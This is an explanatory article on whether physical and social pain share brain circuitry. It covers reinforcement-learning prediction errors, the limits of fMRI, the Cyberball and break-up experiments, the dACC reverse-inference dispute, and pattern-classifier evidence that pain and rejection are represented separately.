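# Shared reward and pain circuits in the brain, and whether artificial agents should copy them

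## What it means for brain systems to share a reward or pain signal

Animals and people repeat actions that brought food, warmth or company, and avoid actions that brought injury or rejection. To do this, the brain has to register whether an outcome was good or bad and change behaviour accordingly. Neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain relies on the same circuits for different kinds of outcome. In a *shared reward system*, several brain systems use the signal from one set of circuits, so a meal, a banknote and a compliment would all act through the same cells. The opposite view is that each system has its own signal. Engineers building an artificial agent with several goals face a similar choice, since they can train all its parts on one reward or give each part its own.

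The best-known test case is *social pain*, the distress that follows rejection, exclusion or the loss of a relationship. A woman whose friends went out without her may say that it hurt, the same word she would use for a burned hand. The word may be a metaphor, or it may be close to literally true if social pain arises in the circuits that produce physical pain. Some researchers expect that it does, because young mammals depend on their carers and evolution could have attached a separation alarm to an existing pain system. But "the same circuits" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

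### Reward, value and prediction error

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, set out its parts and their likely counterparts in the brain. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a single number for how good or bad the outcome was. Because a good move may pay off only later, the agent also keeps a *value* for each state: the total reward it can expect from that point on, with distant rewards counting for less. Learning consists in correcting these values, and the size of each correction depends on the *reward prediction error*:

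δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value of the state the agent has left, and V(s′) is the value of the state it has reached. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes future rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when events turn out better than the agent expected and negative when they turn out worse. The agent then changes V(s) to V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate, which moves the old value part of the way towards the new evidence.

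Suppose an animal expects a reward of 0.4 at a feeding place and gets 1, with no more to follow. The error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the place rises by 0.3 to 0.7. If the animal gets the same reward again, the error is only 0.3 and the value rises to 0.85, so the value changes less as the animal comes to expect the reward. If the second reward had not come, the error would have been −0.7 and the value would have fallen to 0.35.

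The middle term, γV(s′), passes value back from later states to earlier ones. If an unfamiliar bell sounds just before the animal reaches the feeding place, which now has a value of 0.7, and γ is 0.9, then δ = 0 + 0.63 − 0 = 0.63. The bell therefore starts to gain value even though it brings no food. An older psychological model, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, compares the reward only with the current expectation, so it cannot explain how a cue gains value from a later one that predicts reward, as Subramanian and colleagues point out.

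Two systems can receive the same reward but have different prediction errors. If both receive a reward of 1, but one expected 0.4 and the other 0.9, the first has an error of 0.6 and the second an error of 0.1. Anyone who claims that "the brain sends one reward signal everywhere" should therefore specify whether that signal is the reward or the prediction error.

### Where reward and pain arise

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner showed that rats would work for electrical stimulation at particular sites in the brain, which led to the idea of a reward circuit with a definite location. Haber and Knutson (2010), in *The Reward Circuit*, describe this circuit as a loop. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain connect densely to the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, a deep structure that helps select and learn actions. The ventral striatum also receives input from the orbitofrontal cortex,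 which lies above the eyes, and from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface. Some of its output returns to the midbrain, which reaches the prefrontal cortex through the thalamus.

Learning in this loop appears to happen at the connections between incoming cortical fibres and cells of the striatum, where many neuroscientists think the brain stores the values of actions. Dopamine fibres end at these connections and, according to Subramanian and colleagues, deliver the prediction error that changes them. Researchers have also recorded prediction errors outside the dopamine neurons, in the orbitofrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex and the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain.

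Two cortical regions come up often in arguments about shared signals. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface behind the forehead, rises with pleasant tastes, sounds and sights, and with winning money. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is harder to characterise. Haber and Knutson find motivation, thought and movement represented there, and suggest that the region monitors conflict. Its activity rises, for example, when a shopper likes a product but dislikes the price. It also rises during pain, so dACC activity alone is a poor guide to what a person is feeling.

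Physical pain usually begins with *nociception*, the nervous system's detection and transmission of actual or threatened tissue damage. But Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues note in *The Pain Matrix Reloaded* that nociception can trigger brain responses without any feeling of pain, and that pain can occur without nociceptive input. Pain has a sensory side, which covers the stimulus's intensity, location and type, and an affective side, which is how unpleasant it feels. Experimenters can vary the two separately. Researchers usually tie the sensory side mainly to the somatosensory cortex, which maps the body's surface, and the affective side mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temples. Rejection has no location on the skin, so the claim that it shares circuitry with pain is more plausible for the affective side.

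### What functional MRI measures

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons take more oxygen from the blood, but they also release substances that widen nearby vessels, and the extra flow normally more than replaces the oxygen, as *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* explains. The scanner detects this rise in oxygenation, called the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal, after a delay that *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* puts at a few seconds. The image consists of small blocks called voxels. A typical voxel is 3 mm on each side, according to *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis*, whereas cells in the visual cortex that prefer lines of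 the same orientation form columns only about half a millimetre across. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts the number of brain cells in one voxel at about a million.

Even a perfectly sharp image would leave the signal ambiguous. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) relies mainly on evidence from monkeys whose visual systems researchers scanned while recording from them with electrodes. The BOLD signal followed the input to a region and the processing within it more closely than the region's output, and it stayed strong even in cases where the neurons had stopped firing. An "active" region may therefore be one whose output other cells are suppressing. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to BOLD in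 about 40% of voxels with a significant BOLD change. A reanalysis of the data casts considerable doubt on that figure. In 77.2% of the voxels, the estimates of oxygen use were too noisy to establish any direction. Where the direction was clear, increases in BOLD almost always went with increases in oxygen use, but decreases in BOLD mostly did not go with decreases in oxygen use, so they are riskier to interpret.

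### Three possible wirings

In a toy model, an animal has two needs, food and company, and two networks, one that learns about feeding and one that learns about companions. At any moment, f measures how good things are for the animal's need for food, and s measures how good they are for its need for company. The feeding network receives f + ws and the companion network receives s + wf, where the weight w sets how much of the other need's signal each network receives.

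When w = 1, both networks receive the same total. This is a *broadcast signal*, meaning one number sent unchanged to many networks. When w = 0, each network receives a private signal. Values in between give partial sharing, though a real brain could partially share signals in other ways, such as by using one common alarm alongside private signals that carry the details.

If the hungry animal eats while its group ignores it, f = 1 and s = −0.5. If the same thing happens later, when the animal is nearly full, f drops to 0.2.

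| Wiring | Hungry: feeding / companion network | Nearly full: feeding / companion network | Damage to the source of a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast (w = 1) | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.3 / −0.3 | Both networks stop learning |
| Private (w = 0) | 1 / −0.5 | 0.2 / −0.5 | Only the network with the damaged source stops learning |
| Partly shared (w = 0.2) | 0.9 / −0.3 | 0.1 / −0.46 | Loss of the common path removes the leak; loss of a private source mainly affects its own network |

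The difference is clearest in the companion network. Under a broadcast signal, good food rewards this network even while the group is ignoring the animal. If the animal's stomach is full, that reward becomes a punishment, although nothing about the companions has changed. This is a failure of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which action, or which part of a system, caused a reward. Private signals avoid this failure only while the needs are separate, and an animal that must choose between eating and staying with its group has to compare the two somewhere.

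Songbirds come close to the private wiring. Subramanian and colleagues describe an experiment by Murdoch and colleagues in which unpleasant strobe flashes taught birds to avoid a place but didn't change their song, while unpleasant noise bursts changed their song but not their place preferences. If a single aversive signal went to both systems, each event should have changed both behaviors. This pattern, in which two manipulations each change a different measure and leave the other unchanged, is called *separate modifiability*, and it is strong evidence against full sharing. It does not rule out some shared signal too weak for the experiment to detect, or a common signal for other events, such as the sight of a predator.

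Brain damage that impairs two functions together is much weaker evidence about whether they share a circuit than damage that impairs only one. If a stroke impairs a patient's response to both pain and rejection, both responses may depend on one circuit, or the stroke may have destroyed two separate circuits that run side by side. The stroke might also have impaired a later process, such as attention or the ability to report a feeling.

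In primates, the anatomy supports the middle option. Haber and Knutson conclude that the system of loops through the striatum and its neighbours allows both parallel and integrated processing. For years the dominant view was that these loops were parallel and segregated, with separate paths for emotion, thought and movement, but later work found many points where they interact. Subramanian and colleagues describe recordings made during a choice between juices that fit this conclusion. Neurons in a motor area carried the value of the eye movements, while neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex carried the value of the juices, so a single decision drew on at least two value signals.

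### The levels at which sharing can occur

An experiment reported as showing that rejection and pain share circuitry may have tested any of five things. The same region may be active in both states. The pattern of activity across that region's voxels may match in both. The same individual neurons may respond to both. Both states may depend on the same chemistry, such as dopamine or the brain's own opioids. Or the two may share a learning signal, so that an outcome of one kind changes what the other system learns.

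Two states can strongly activate the same region of cortex in different patterns, with different voxels most active in each. Even when the patterns match, the neurons may differ. If neurons that respond to pain and neurons that respond to rejection are intermixed throughout a region, every voxel averages over both populations and the two maps can look alike. Logothetis, in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008), warns that the most common experimental designs are likely to miss overlapping networks of neurons with different functions. He also cautions that two distinguishable patterns do not prove that there are two distinct populations of neurons.

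A single neuron may respond to both events through separate inputs that use different transmitters, so a drug that blocks one input would leave the other intact. Dopamine neurons also differ from one another in what they respond to, so they can't be treated as interchangeable. Shared chemistry is weak evidence of shared function. For example, opioid painkillers cause constipation because the gut has the same kind of receptor as the brain, even though digestion and pain are different functions.

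Even if a drug dulls the pain of both a burn and an insult, the two kinds of pain may not share a teaching signal. To show that two systems share one, an experimenter has to deliver one kind of outcome and measure learning in the other system, as in the songbird study. Two systems can also share a teaching signal without overlapping in a brain scan. A single dopamine signal could train two networks at opposite ends of the cortex, and a scan that compared only those networks would find no overlap.

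### Neural reuse

Social pain may be an example of a more general process. In *Neural reuse*, Anderson (2010) argues that brains commonly put circuits established for one purpose to new uses, often without losing the original function. This requires neither injury nor much change inside the circuit, since new connections to other parts of the brain may be enough. A brain built by reuse would take on new tasks by recombining old parts instead of growing a new part for each task, as a strictly modular brain would.

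For example, *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2013) describes a region in the left frontal lobe that is active both when people represent their fingers and when they represent quantities. Studies that stimulated the brain magnetically or with electrodes disrupted both abilities. Anderson and Penner-Wilger also searched a database of 2,603 imaging experiments and found 80 tasks that activated the same small region, including tests of memory, language, attention and movement.

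They also tested reuse against rival theories across the whole brain. For each of ten kinds of task, such as vision, emotion or reasoning, they built a network of brain regions, linking those that were active together more often than chance would predict. They measured the overlap between each pair of networks as twice the number of shared elements divided by the total in both, so two networks of ten regions with six in common score 12/20, or 0.6. The networks should share few regions or links if the brain is modular, and many of both if every region takes part in every task. The average overlap was 0.60 for regions but only 0.09 for links. Random networks of the same size scored 0.50 and 0.14, so the real networks shared more regions and fewer links than expected by chance.

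These numbers matter for social pain because two tasks can use largely the same regions yet share very few functional connections, so a shared region is poor evidence of a shared circuit. The connections are statistical associations across experiments, not nerve fibres, and each region contains a vast number of cells, so the analysis cannot show that any individual neuron serves two purposes.

Overlap between mental activities is also common. In another analysis that Anderson and Penner-Wilger report, 78 large brain regions were each active in an average of 95 tasks, spread over nine of eleven kinds. When the researchers divided the brain into 1,054 smaller regions, those with enough data averaged five kinds. Part of that drop must come from having fewer experiments that found activity in each small region, but coarse maps do make brain areas look more versatile. If almost any two mental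 activities share some large region, we would expect rejection and pain to share one even if they had no special relationship.

Not everyone accepts reuse as a law of brain organisation. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a commentary on Anderson's article, observes that chemistry, genetics, physics and linguistics have their own forms of reuse. It uses the case of speech sounds to argue that each form arises from constraints specific to its field. On that view, the neural examples are a fortunate convergence and not the product of one principle. This matters for social pain because a general law would make reuse more likely in any particular case, and without one, each case has to be judged on its own evidence.

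### "Pain matrix" and "reward matrix"

Brain-imaging researchers use the name "pain matrix" for the regions that most reliably respond to painful stimuli: the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula and the cingulate cortex. Many came to treat activity there as an objective sign that a person is in pain, because the responses often grow with the pain intensity that people report, and distraction can reduce both.

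Legrain and colleagues argue that activity in the "pain matrix", a network of brain regions that responds to painful stimuli, is not enough to show that a person is in pain. In one experiment, volunteers received three identical painful laser pulses a second apart. The brain's electrical response shrank after the first pulse, but the reported pain stayed the same. In other experiments, painful stimuli evoked responses in sleepers who did not wake, and some activity persisted even in patients in a vegetative state. Painless stimuli can also produce a similar pattern of activity. They propose that the network detects salient events, meaning those that stand out and may threaten the body, whichever sense they arrive through. They do not deny that the cortex helps to generate pain, and they note that researchers have never agreed on one definition of the "pain matrix".

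"Reward matrix" is an informal term modelled on the contested term "pain matrix". Anatomists instead speak of the reward circuit, which they define by its connections. Haber and Knutson note that cells throughout the cortex fire in response to rewarding stimuli, so a "matrix" defined by activity would have no obvious boundary.

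## Checking for shared brain regions in physical and social pain

Most early research on social pain tested for the simplest kind of sharing, in which social and physical pain use the same brain region. Researchers made people feel rejected while scanning their brains and checked whether activity rose in regions that also respond to painful stimuli. It did in the first experiment, but later studies have often failed to reproduce the best-known result. Even a perfect match would not show what the shared region was doing.

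### Why attachment might depend on the pain system

Young mammals are so helpless that one that loses its carer will probably die. Evolution may therefore have attached a separation alarm to the pain system, which already makes an animal stop what it is doing and deal with a threat. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) take this idea from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp in *Does Rejection Hurt?*. They also point out that many languages, including English, describe separation in words for physical injury.

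Eisenberger's *The Neural Bases of Social Pain* adds evidence from brain damage and stimulation. Squirrel monkeys normally call out when they lose contact with their group, but they stopped doing so spontaneously after surgeons removed their cingulate cortex. Electrical stimulation of the anterior cingulate can trigger such cries. In people, surgeons have destroyed part of the dACC to relieve chronic pain, and patients report that they can still feel and locate the pain but that it no longer bothers them. These findings link the anterior cingulate to both separation and the unpleasantness of pain. However, the lesions that silenced the monkeys covered both the ventral and dorsal parts of the anterior cingulate, and a monkey that stops crying may still feel distress but be unable to start the call.

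Eisenberger draws several predictions from the hypothesis. Rejection should activate regions that respond to physical pain, especially those that make pain unpleasant. People who are more sensitive to one kind of pain should be more sensitive to the other, and anything that raises or lowers one should do the same to the other.

### The Cyberball experiment

The 2003 experiment tested the prediction about shared brain regions with Cyberball, a computer game in which three players throw a ball to one another. According to Scientific American, the participants were 13 college students. Each lay in a scanner and believed that the other two players were people in scanners of their own, but a program controlled both of those players.

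Each participant had three scans, always in the same order. Before the first, the researchers told the participant that a technical fault was delaying the connection, so the participant could only watch the other two play. In the second scan, everyone played. In the third, the participant received seven throws, and then the other two threw only to each other, about 45 times. Afterwards, the participants filled in questionnaires about how excluded and distressed they had felt.

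The main analysis compared brain activity during exclusion with activity during normal play. The dACC and the anterior insula were both more active during exclusion. The increase in the dACC was larger in people who reported more distress, with a correlation of 0.88 at the strongest point, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Activity in the insula was not correlated with distress. A region on the right underside of the frontal lobe was more active in people who reported less distress. Eisenberger and colleagues proposed that this region reduces distress by damping activity in the anterior cingulate.

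A correlation of 0.88 between a questionnaire and a brain scan is remarkably high. With only 13 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.7 to pass the study's statistical threshold, so the researchers could not have reported a modest one. They also searched many voxels, and the strongest results of such a search tend to be overestimates. The relationship may have been real, but the study's estimate of its size is unreliable. No participant received a physically painful stimulus, so the researchers had to compare their results with maps of physical pain from other laboratories.

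Attention might also explain the dACC activity. The dACC responds to conflict and to tasks that demand concentration, and a player who suddenly stops getting the ball has reason to pay attention. Eisenberger and colleagues argued that attention alone would not explain why activity rose with reported distress. They also noted that the dACC was more active while participants watched the game than while they played it, even though playing should take more attention.

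The result from the watching scan also complicates their own account, because nobody had rejected the participants yet. Participants believed that a fault was keeping them out. Eisenberger and colleagues call this "implicit" exclusion and suggest that the brain registers it anyway, but the activity might come from watching instead of throwing. To protect the cover story, they did not ask participants after that scan how they had felt, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

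The location of the activity is also disputed. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni built Neurosynth, a database that links words in the abstracts of more than 11,000 imaging studies to the places where those studies found activity. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (Yarkoni, 2015), he looked up the point where activity had the 0.88 correlation with distress. Studies that report activity there tend to use words such as "motor", and the point has no significant association with "pain". He places it in or near the supplementary motor area, which lies above the dACC and helps to prepare movements. The peak for exclusion compared with normal play was more than a centimetre further forward, so his criticism applies mainly to the correlation with distress.

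Eisenberger's review lists several later Cyberball studies with similar findings, but it counts a finding as similar if the activity was in the dACC, the anterior insula or both. A study that found activity only in the insula supports the general idea of overlap but doesn't reproduce the dACC result.

### Comparing a break-up with painful heat

A better test gives the same people both kinds of pain. Kross, Berman and colleagues (2011) did this in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*, with people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. According to Florida Tech's *Rejection Hurts*, the 40 participants' relationships had ended within the previous six months. In one task, participants looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about being rejected, and in another they received painful heat.

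Both tasks raised activity in the dACC and the anterior insula, as well as in the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, two regions that researchers usually connect with the sensory side of pain. This was a stronger claim than the one from Cyberball, which concerned only the unpleasantness of pain. Kross and colleagues argued that the sensory regions also become active when rejection is intense enough, and a break-up is certainly worse than being left out of a ball-tossing game for a few minutes.

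To show that these regions are specific to pain, the researchers compared their locations with a database of over 500 published studies. *Physical pain and social rejection* (Bownds, 2011) quotes part of their summary, which reports a positive predictive value of up to 88%. This value is the proportion of cases with activity at a location that involve physical pain, and it depends heavily on how common pain is among the cases compared. The finding about rejection also counts against it, because people whose posterior insula responds to a photograph show activity there without being burned. Either rejection engages a pain process, or the region is less specific to pain than the database suggested.

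### Why activity in a region does not identify a feeling

According to the argument from Cyberball, rejection engages the machinery of pain, since both activate the dACC. Researchers call this *reverse inference*, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. But the probability of activity given pain differs from the probability of pain given activity. Yarkoni points out that if a region is active in 80% of memory tasks, activity there does not mean an 80% chance that the person is remembering something, because many other tasks may activate the region just as often.

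Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

P(pain | activity) = P(activity | pain) × P(pain) / P(activity)

The term P(pain) is the *prior*, the probability of pain before anyone looks at the scan. In a follow-up post, *Still not selective* (2015), Yarkoni reports that the word "pain" occurs in only about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth, while "memory" occurs in about 16%. Neurosynth's website displays results as if every term occurred in half of all studies, so that users can compare rare terms with common ones.

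For example, suppose a point in the dACC is active in 40% of pain studies and 9% of all other studies, which makes activity more than four times as likely in a pain study. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 studies.

| | 3.5% of studies are about pain | 50% of studies are about pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pain studies with activity | 14 of 35 | 200 of 500 |
| Other studies with activity | 87 of 965 | 45 of 500 |
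| Chance that a study with activity is about pain | 14% | 82% |

The brain behaves identically in both columns. The probability of pain falls from 82% to 14% only because other studies far outnumber pain studies.

### Is the dACC selective for pain?

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, accepted that showing pain activates the dACC was not enough, and used the Neurosynth database to test whether pain could be inferred from dACC activity. They first confirmed that studies of pain, mental control, conflict and salience all report activity in the dACC. They then tested which of these topics could be inferred from activity at eight evenly spaced points along its midline. Pain could be inferred at seven points, conflict at one, and mental control and salience at none. When they ranked all the psychological terms in the database, "pain"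 came top at six of the eight points.

They also offered an explanation for the region's confusing reputation. In studies that use the term "dACC", the most consistently reported activity is slightly above the dACC, in the supplementary motor area. Some of the functions that researchers assign to the dACC may therefore belong to the supplementary motor area. Yarkoni admits he has made this mistake and says the 2003 study made it too.

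Yarkoni's main objection is that Lieberman and Eisenberger ranked the terms by z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association itself. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can give firmer evidence of a small benefit than a trial with 100 patients can of a large one. Their analysis drew on 410 studies of pain but only 222 of salience. When Yarkoni ranked terms by probability instead, with the artificial 50% prior, the top term at one point in the dACC was "experiencing" at 86%, followed by "pain" at 82% and "empathic" at 81%. With the real frequencies, the probability of "pain" was no higher than 10% at most points in the dACC, and "motor" was considerably more likely.

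Such comparisons are also biased toward pain, because a heat device can reliably cause intense pain, whereas the photographs in a typical study of emotion cause mild disgust or fear. If the dACC responded to all unpleasant states in proportion to their strength, pain studies would still report activity there more often.

In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and colleagues repeated the calculation without relying on word counts. Tor Wager, who had co-written the break-up study, and members of his laboratory took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain, and found 647 studies in the database with activity within 8 mm of it. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and classified each study by topic. Only 12% were about pain, while 50% were about cognition and 20% about social or emotional processes. They added that recordings from individual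 cells have found that only a small minority of dACC neurons respond to pain. One side in the dispute did the classification, but its bias would have to be very large to reduce a true majority to 12%.

In *Reply to Wager et al*, Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) called for "fair priors" and for effects adjusted for hit rates. They have a point about priors because, as Yarkoni concedes, the 3.5% figure reflects which topics scientists choose to study, not how often people are in pain. An equal prior is reasonable for judging which of two topics the activity favours. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also warned that their 82% figure did not mean a study had an 82% chance of being about pain.

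Cyberball participants, however, receive no painful stimulus, so the prior probability of physical pain is very low. With a prior of 1%, the rates in the invented example give about a 4% probability of pain. Activity in the dACC carries some information about pain, since 12% is more than three times the frequency of the word "pain" in the database. Yarkoni agrees that parts of the dACC, particularly towards the back, are active more often in studies of painful stimulation. But this association is much too weak for researchers to identify a process in a new experiment from dACC activity alone.

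### What later Cyberball studies found

The dispute about what dACC activity means rests on the assumption that exclusion produces that activity. *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion* (Labek and Viviani, 2024) summarises four meta-analyses that tested this assumption by pooling the results of many experiments. Cacioppo and colleagues (2013) and Vijayakumar and colleagues (2017) found no significant effect in the dACC, and Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021) concluded that Cyberball does not reliably activate it.

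Rotge and colleagues (2015) are the exception, as they found activity in both the dorsal and ventral parts of the anterior cingulate. Lieberman and Eisenberger report that this analysis covered 33 studies and that the strongest response was in the dorsal part. But even in this analysis, activity rose with reported distress mainly in the ventral part.

The four analyses probably share many experiments, so they are not independent. Still, Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge that researchers tend to report activity where they expect it. After 2003 that tendency should have favoured the dACC, so its absence from three of the four analyses is more informative. The regions that recur are the ventral anterior cingulate and the inferior frontal gyrus, on the lower side of the frontal lobe. The ventral anterior cingulate belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions whose activity often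 falls when people concentrate on a demanding task.

This suggests a problem with the usual comparison between included and ignored players. Included players have to follow the ball and choose where to throw it, while ignored players can only watch, so the difference in their brain activity may reflect the effect of having nothing to do. Labek and Viviani therefore added a comparison with the opening phase, in which participants watch without expecting to play.

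They scanned 26 people with arterial spin labelling, a method that measures blood flow and suits states lasting minutes. Compared with play, exclusion raised blood flow in the inferior frontal gyrus and the ventral anterior cingulate. They found no effect in the dACC, even without the usual correction for testing many locations. Watching the game, also compared with play, produced an overlapping pattern with the same main centres. Exclusion raised blood flow in the inferior frontal gyrus and the ventral anterior cingulate somewhat more than watching did, but these differences were significant only under a more lenient test restricted to those regions.

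The missing dACC effect would be weak evidence on its own. Labek and Viviani estimate that the study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, ranged from 20% to nearly 100% depending on the region. Power also falls towards the top of the brain, and the dACC lies above the ventral region where they found an effect. Some participants may not have minded being excluded much, and the study did not ask them how it felt. The overlap between exclusion and watching is harder to dismiss, because it depends on effects that the study detected.

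In *The heart of social pain*, Dembling, Abaya and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample. They mainly studied blood pressure, but they also tested whether people who felt worse after Cyberball had shown more activity in the dACC or the anterior insula. Among the 43 people in the brain analysis, they found no relationship in either region, whether they compared exclusion with normal play or with a shape-matching task that required similar button presses. The participants had noticed that they were being excluded, as they estimated on average that they had received about 16% of the throws.

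A sample of 43 would almost certainly have revealed a correlation near 0.88, though it could easily have missed one of 0.3. Dembling and colleagues averaged activity over each region, which could hide a response in a small part of it. They suggest that tasks with many separate rejections would measure individual differences more reliably. Even so, the very strong correlation between distress and dACC activity in the 2003 study now looks like a product of that study's small sample.

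### What overlap can establish

Comparing brain regions is most useful for ruling claims out. If large, sensitive studies found that social exclusion did not change dACC activity, they would refute the idea that this region serves both physical and social pain. If a region does respond to both, they may share a pain circuit, or the region may only be responding to surprise. Some overlap is likely anyway, because large brain regions take part in many tasks.

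Eisenberger has replied to such doubts in several ways. When critics objected that many things activate the dACC, she and Lieberman said they were calling it "selective" for pain only in a weak sense, meaning that pain activates it more reliably than mental control, conflict or salience do. In the strong sense, only pain would activate it. Yarkoni thinks the weak sense isn't what the word ordinarily means. It is also not enough for the argument about rejection, because a response to exclusion could still come from one of the other processes.

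Lieberman and Eisenberger also reply that the dACC may respond to threats to lasting survival needs, such as injury. A few studies have found activity there during hunger, thirst and breathlessness, and social animals also need company to survive. On this account, the supplementary motor area handles temporary goals, such as not pressing a button when a certain letter appears. Lieberman and Eisenberger call this the most speculative part of their paper, and Wager and colleagues object that it appears inconsistent with the claim that the dACC is selective for pain. If the account is right, rejection and injury share a general alarm system, and calling it the pain system would be misleading.

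Eisenberger also relies on the predictions about behaviour, which do not depend on what the dACC does. In one experiment, people who found painful heat very unpleasant at lower temperatures later reported more distress when the other players excluded them from Cyberball. The relationship remained after she and her colleagues controlled for anxiety and neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative feelings. In a study of 125 people, carriers of an opioid receptor gene variant that earlier research had linked to greater pain sensitivity described themselves as more sensitive to rejection. Among the 30 who also played Cyberball in a scanner, carriers showed more activity in the dACC and the anterior insula during exclusion.

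A shared pain circuit could explain such correlations, but so could a general sensitivity to unpleasant events that the questionnaires did not fully capture. The direct test of whether one kind of pain increases the other gave less support for a shared circuit. Participants received painful heat during Cyberball, and those whom the others excluded did not, on average, rate it as more unpleasant than those who were still playing. Eisenberger called for more experiments that give the same people both kinds of pain. Such experiments can also compare the detailed patterns of activity within a region. Wager and colleagues cite work by Woo and colleagues (2014) that found different patterns for pain and rejection within the dACC.

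## Checking whether the activity patterns match

Painful heat and rejection can activate the same brain region but produce different patterns of activity within it. Averaging activity over the region hides this difference because it discards which voxels were most active. Researchers have therefore used *pattern classifiers*, programs that learn to recognise a state such as pain from the activity of many voxels at once. If a classifier trained to recognise pain also responds to rejection, the two states probably produce similar patterns. In the best-known experiment on this question, the classifier did not respond to rejection, although the results differed in some regions outside the usual pain areas.

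### How a pattern classifier works

The table shows a hypothetical region with only four voxels. It lists how much each voxel's activity rises when painful heat replaces mild warmth, and when a photograph of an ex-partner replaces one of a friend.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat compared with warmth | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ex-partner compared with friend | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

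Every voxel becomes more active in both cases, and the average rises by the same amount, so an ordinary activation map would show complete overlap. But the correlation between the two rows is zero, so knowing which voxels respond most to heat doesn't help predict which respond most to the ex-partner.

A linear classifier multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the weights for recognising heat are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Heat raises the score by 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 4, while the ex-partner's photograph changes it by 3 + 1 − 3 − 1 = 0. With the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1, the photograph raises the score by 4 and heat leaves it unchanged.

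To test a classifier, researchers can give it two images of the same person's brain, one recorded during heat and one during warmth. It labels the image with the higher score as heat, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier learns its weights from examples, and with thousands of voxels it can almost always find weights that fit both the pattern and the noise in those examples. A fair test therefore needs people whose scans weren't used in training.

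### The break-up experiment, analysed again

Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, reanalysed the data from the earlier break-up study and added 20 participants, making 60 in all. Participants viewed a photograph of their ex-partner and felt painful heat on the forearm. For comparison, they also viewed a photograph of a friend, which they paired with a happy memory, and felt mild warmth on the forearm. Each participant had eight trials of each kind, and each photograph or period of heat lasted 15 seconds. The researchers set the temperatures for each person, aiming for a pain rating of 8 out of 10 in the painful trials. On average, participants rated seeing the ex-partner at least as bad as the heat (4.28 against 4.07 on a five-point scale).

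After losing one participant's trial data, the researchers trained two classifiers on voxels from across the brain. They trained one to distinguish heat from the other three conditions, and the other to distinguish the ex-partner condition from the other three. Each classifier was trained on 58 people and tested on the remaining one, and the researchers repeated this until everyone had been the test case once.

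| Test | Pain classifier | Rejection classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Heat or warmth? | 92% | 59% |
| Ex-partner or friend? | 59% | 80% |
| Heat or ex-partner? | 100% | 88% |

With 59 people, an accuracy of 59% is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The weights of the two classifiers were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04.

The researchers then examined the regions at the centre of the dispute: the dACC, the anterior insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula. Average activity rose in all four during both heat and rejection, as the earlier study had found, but the activity patterns for the two were not significantly correlated in any region.

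A further analysis used scans of 91 other people resting with their eyes closed. When the dACC's pain pattern strengthened in these scans, activity tended to rise in the thalamus and the posterior insula, which both receive signals about tissue damage. The rejection pattern tracked activity more closely in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the temporoparietal junction, a region behind the ear that is often active when people think about others' thoughts. The two patterns seem to belong to different networks even though they occupy the same piece of cortex.

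Kross and Wager worked on both studies, and in the new one they and their new colleagues rejected the earlier interpretation. The earlier study had compared where activity rose, while the new one compared the pattern of activity. According to Woo and colleagues, the 20 extra participants did not cause the change in interpretation.

### What separate modifiability excludes

Woo and colleagues apply separate modifiability, the criterion that the songbird experiment met, to patterns of brain activity. They use it to argue against the common suggestion that the dACC and the anterior insula respond to anything salient, whether or not it hurts.

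Suppose that the pain pattern and the rejection pattern both measure salience. The results would then have the following implications:

1. Heat raises the pain pattern, so this pattern is sensitive enough to detect salience.
2. The ex-partner's photograph does not raise the pain pattern, so the photograph must be less salient than the heat.
3. The photograph does raise the rejection pattern, so this pattern can detect salience too.
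4. Heat does not raise the rejection pattern, so the heat must be less salient than the photograph.

The second and fourth statements contradict each other, so the patterns cannot both measure salience, arousal, general unpleasantness or any other single quantity.

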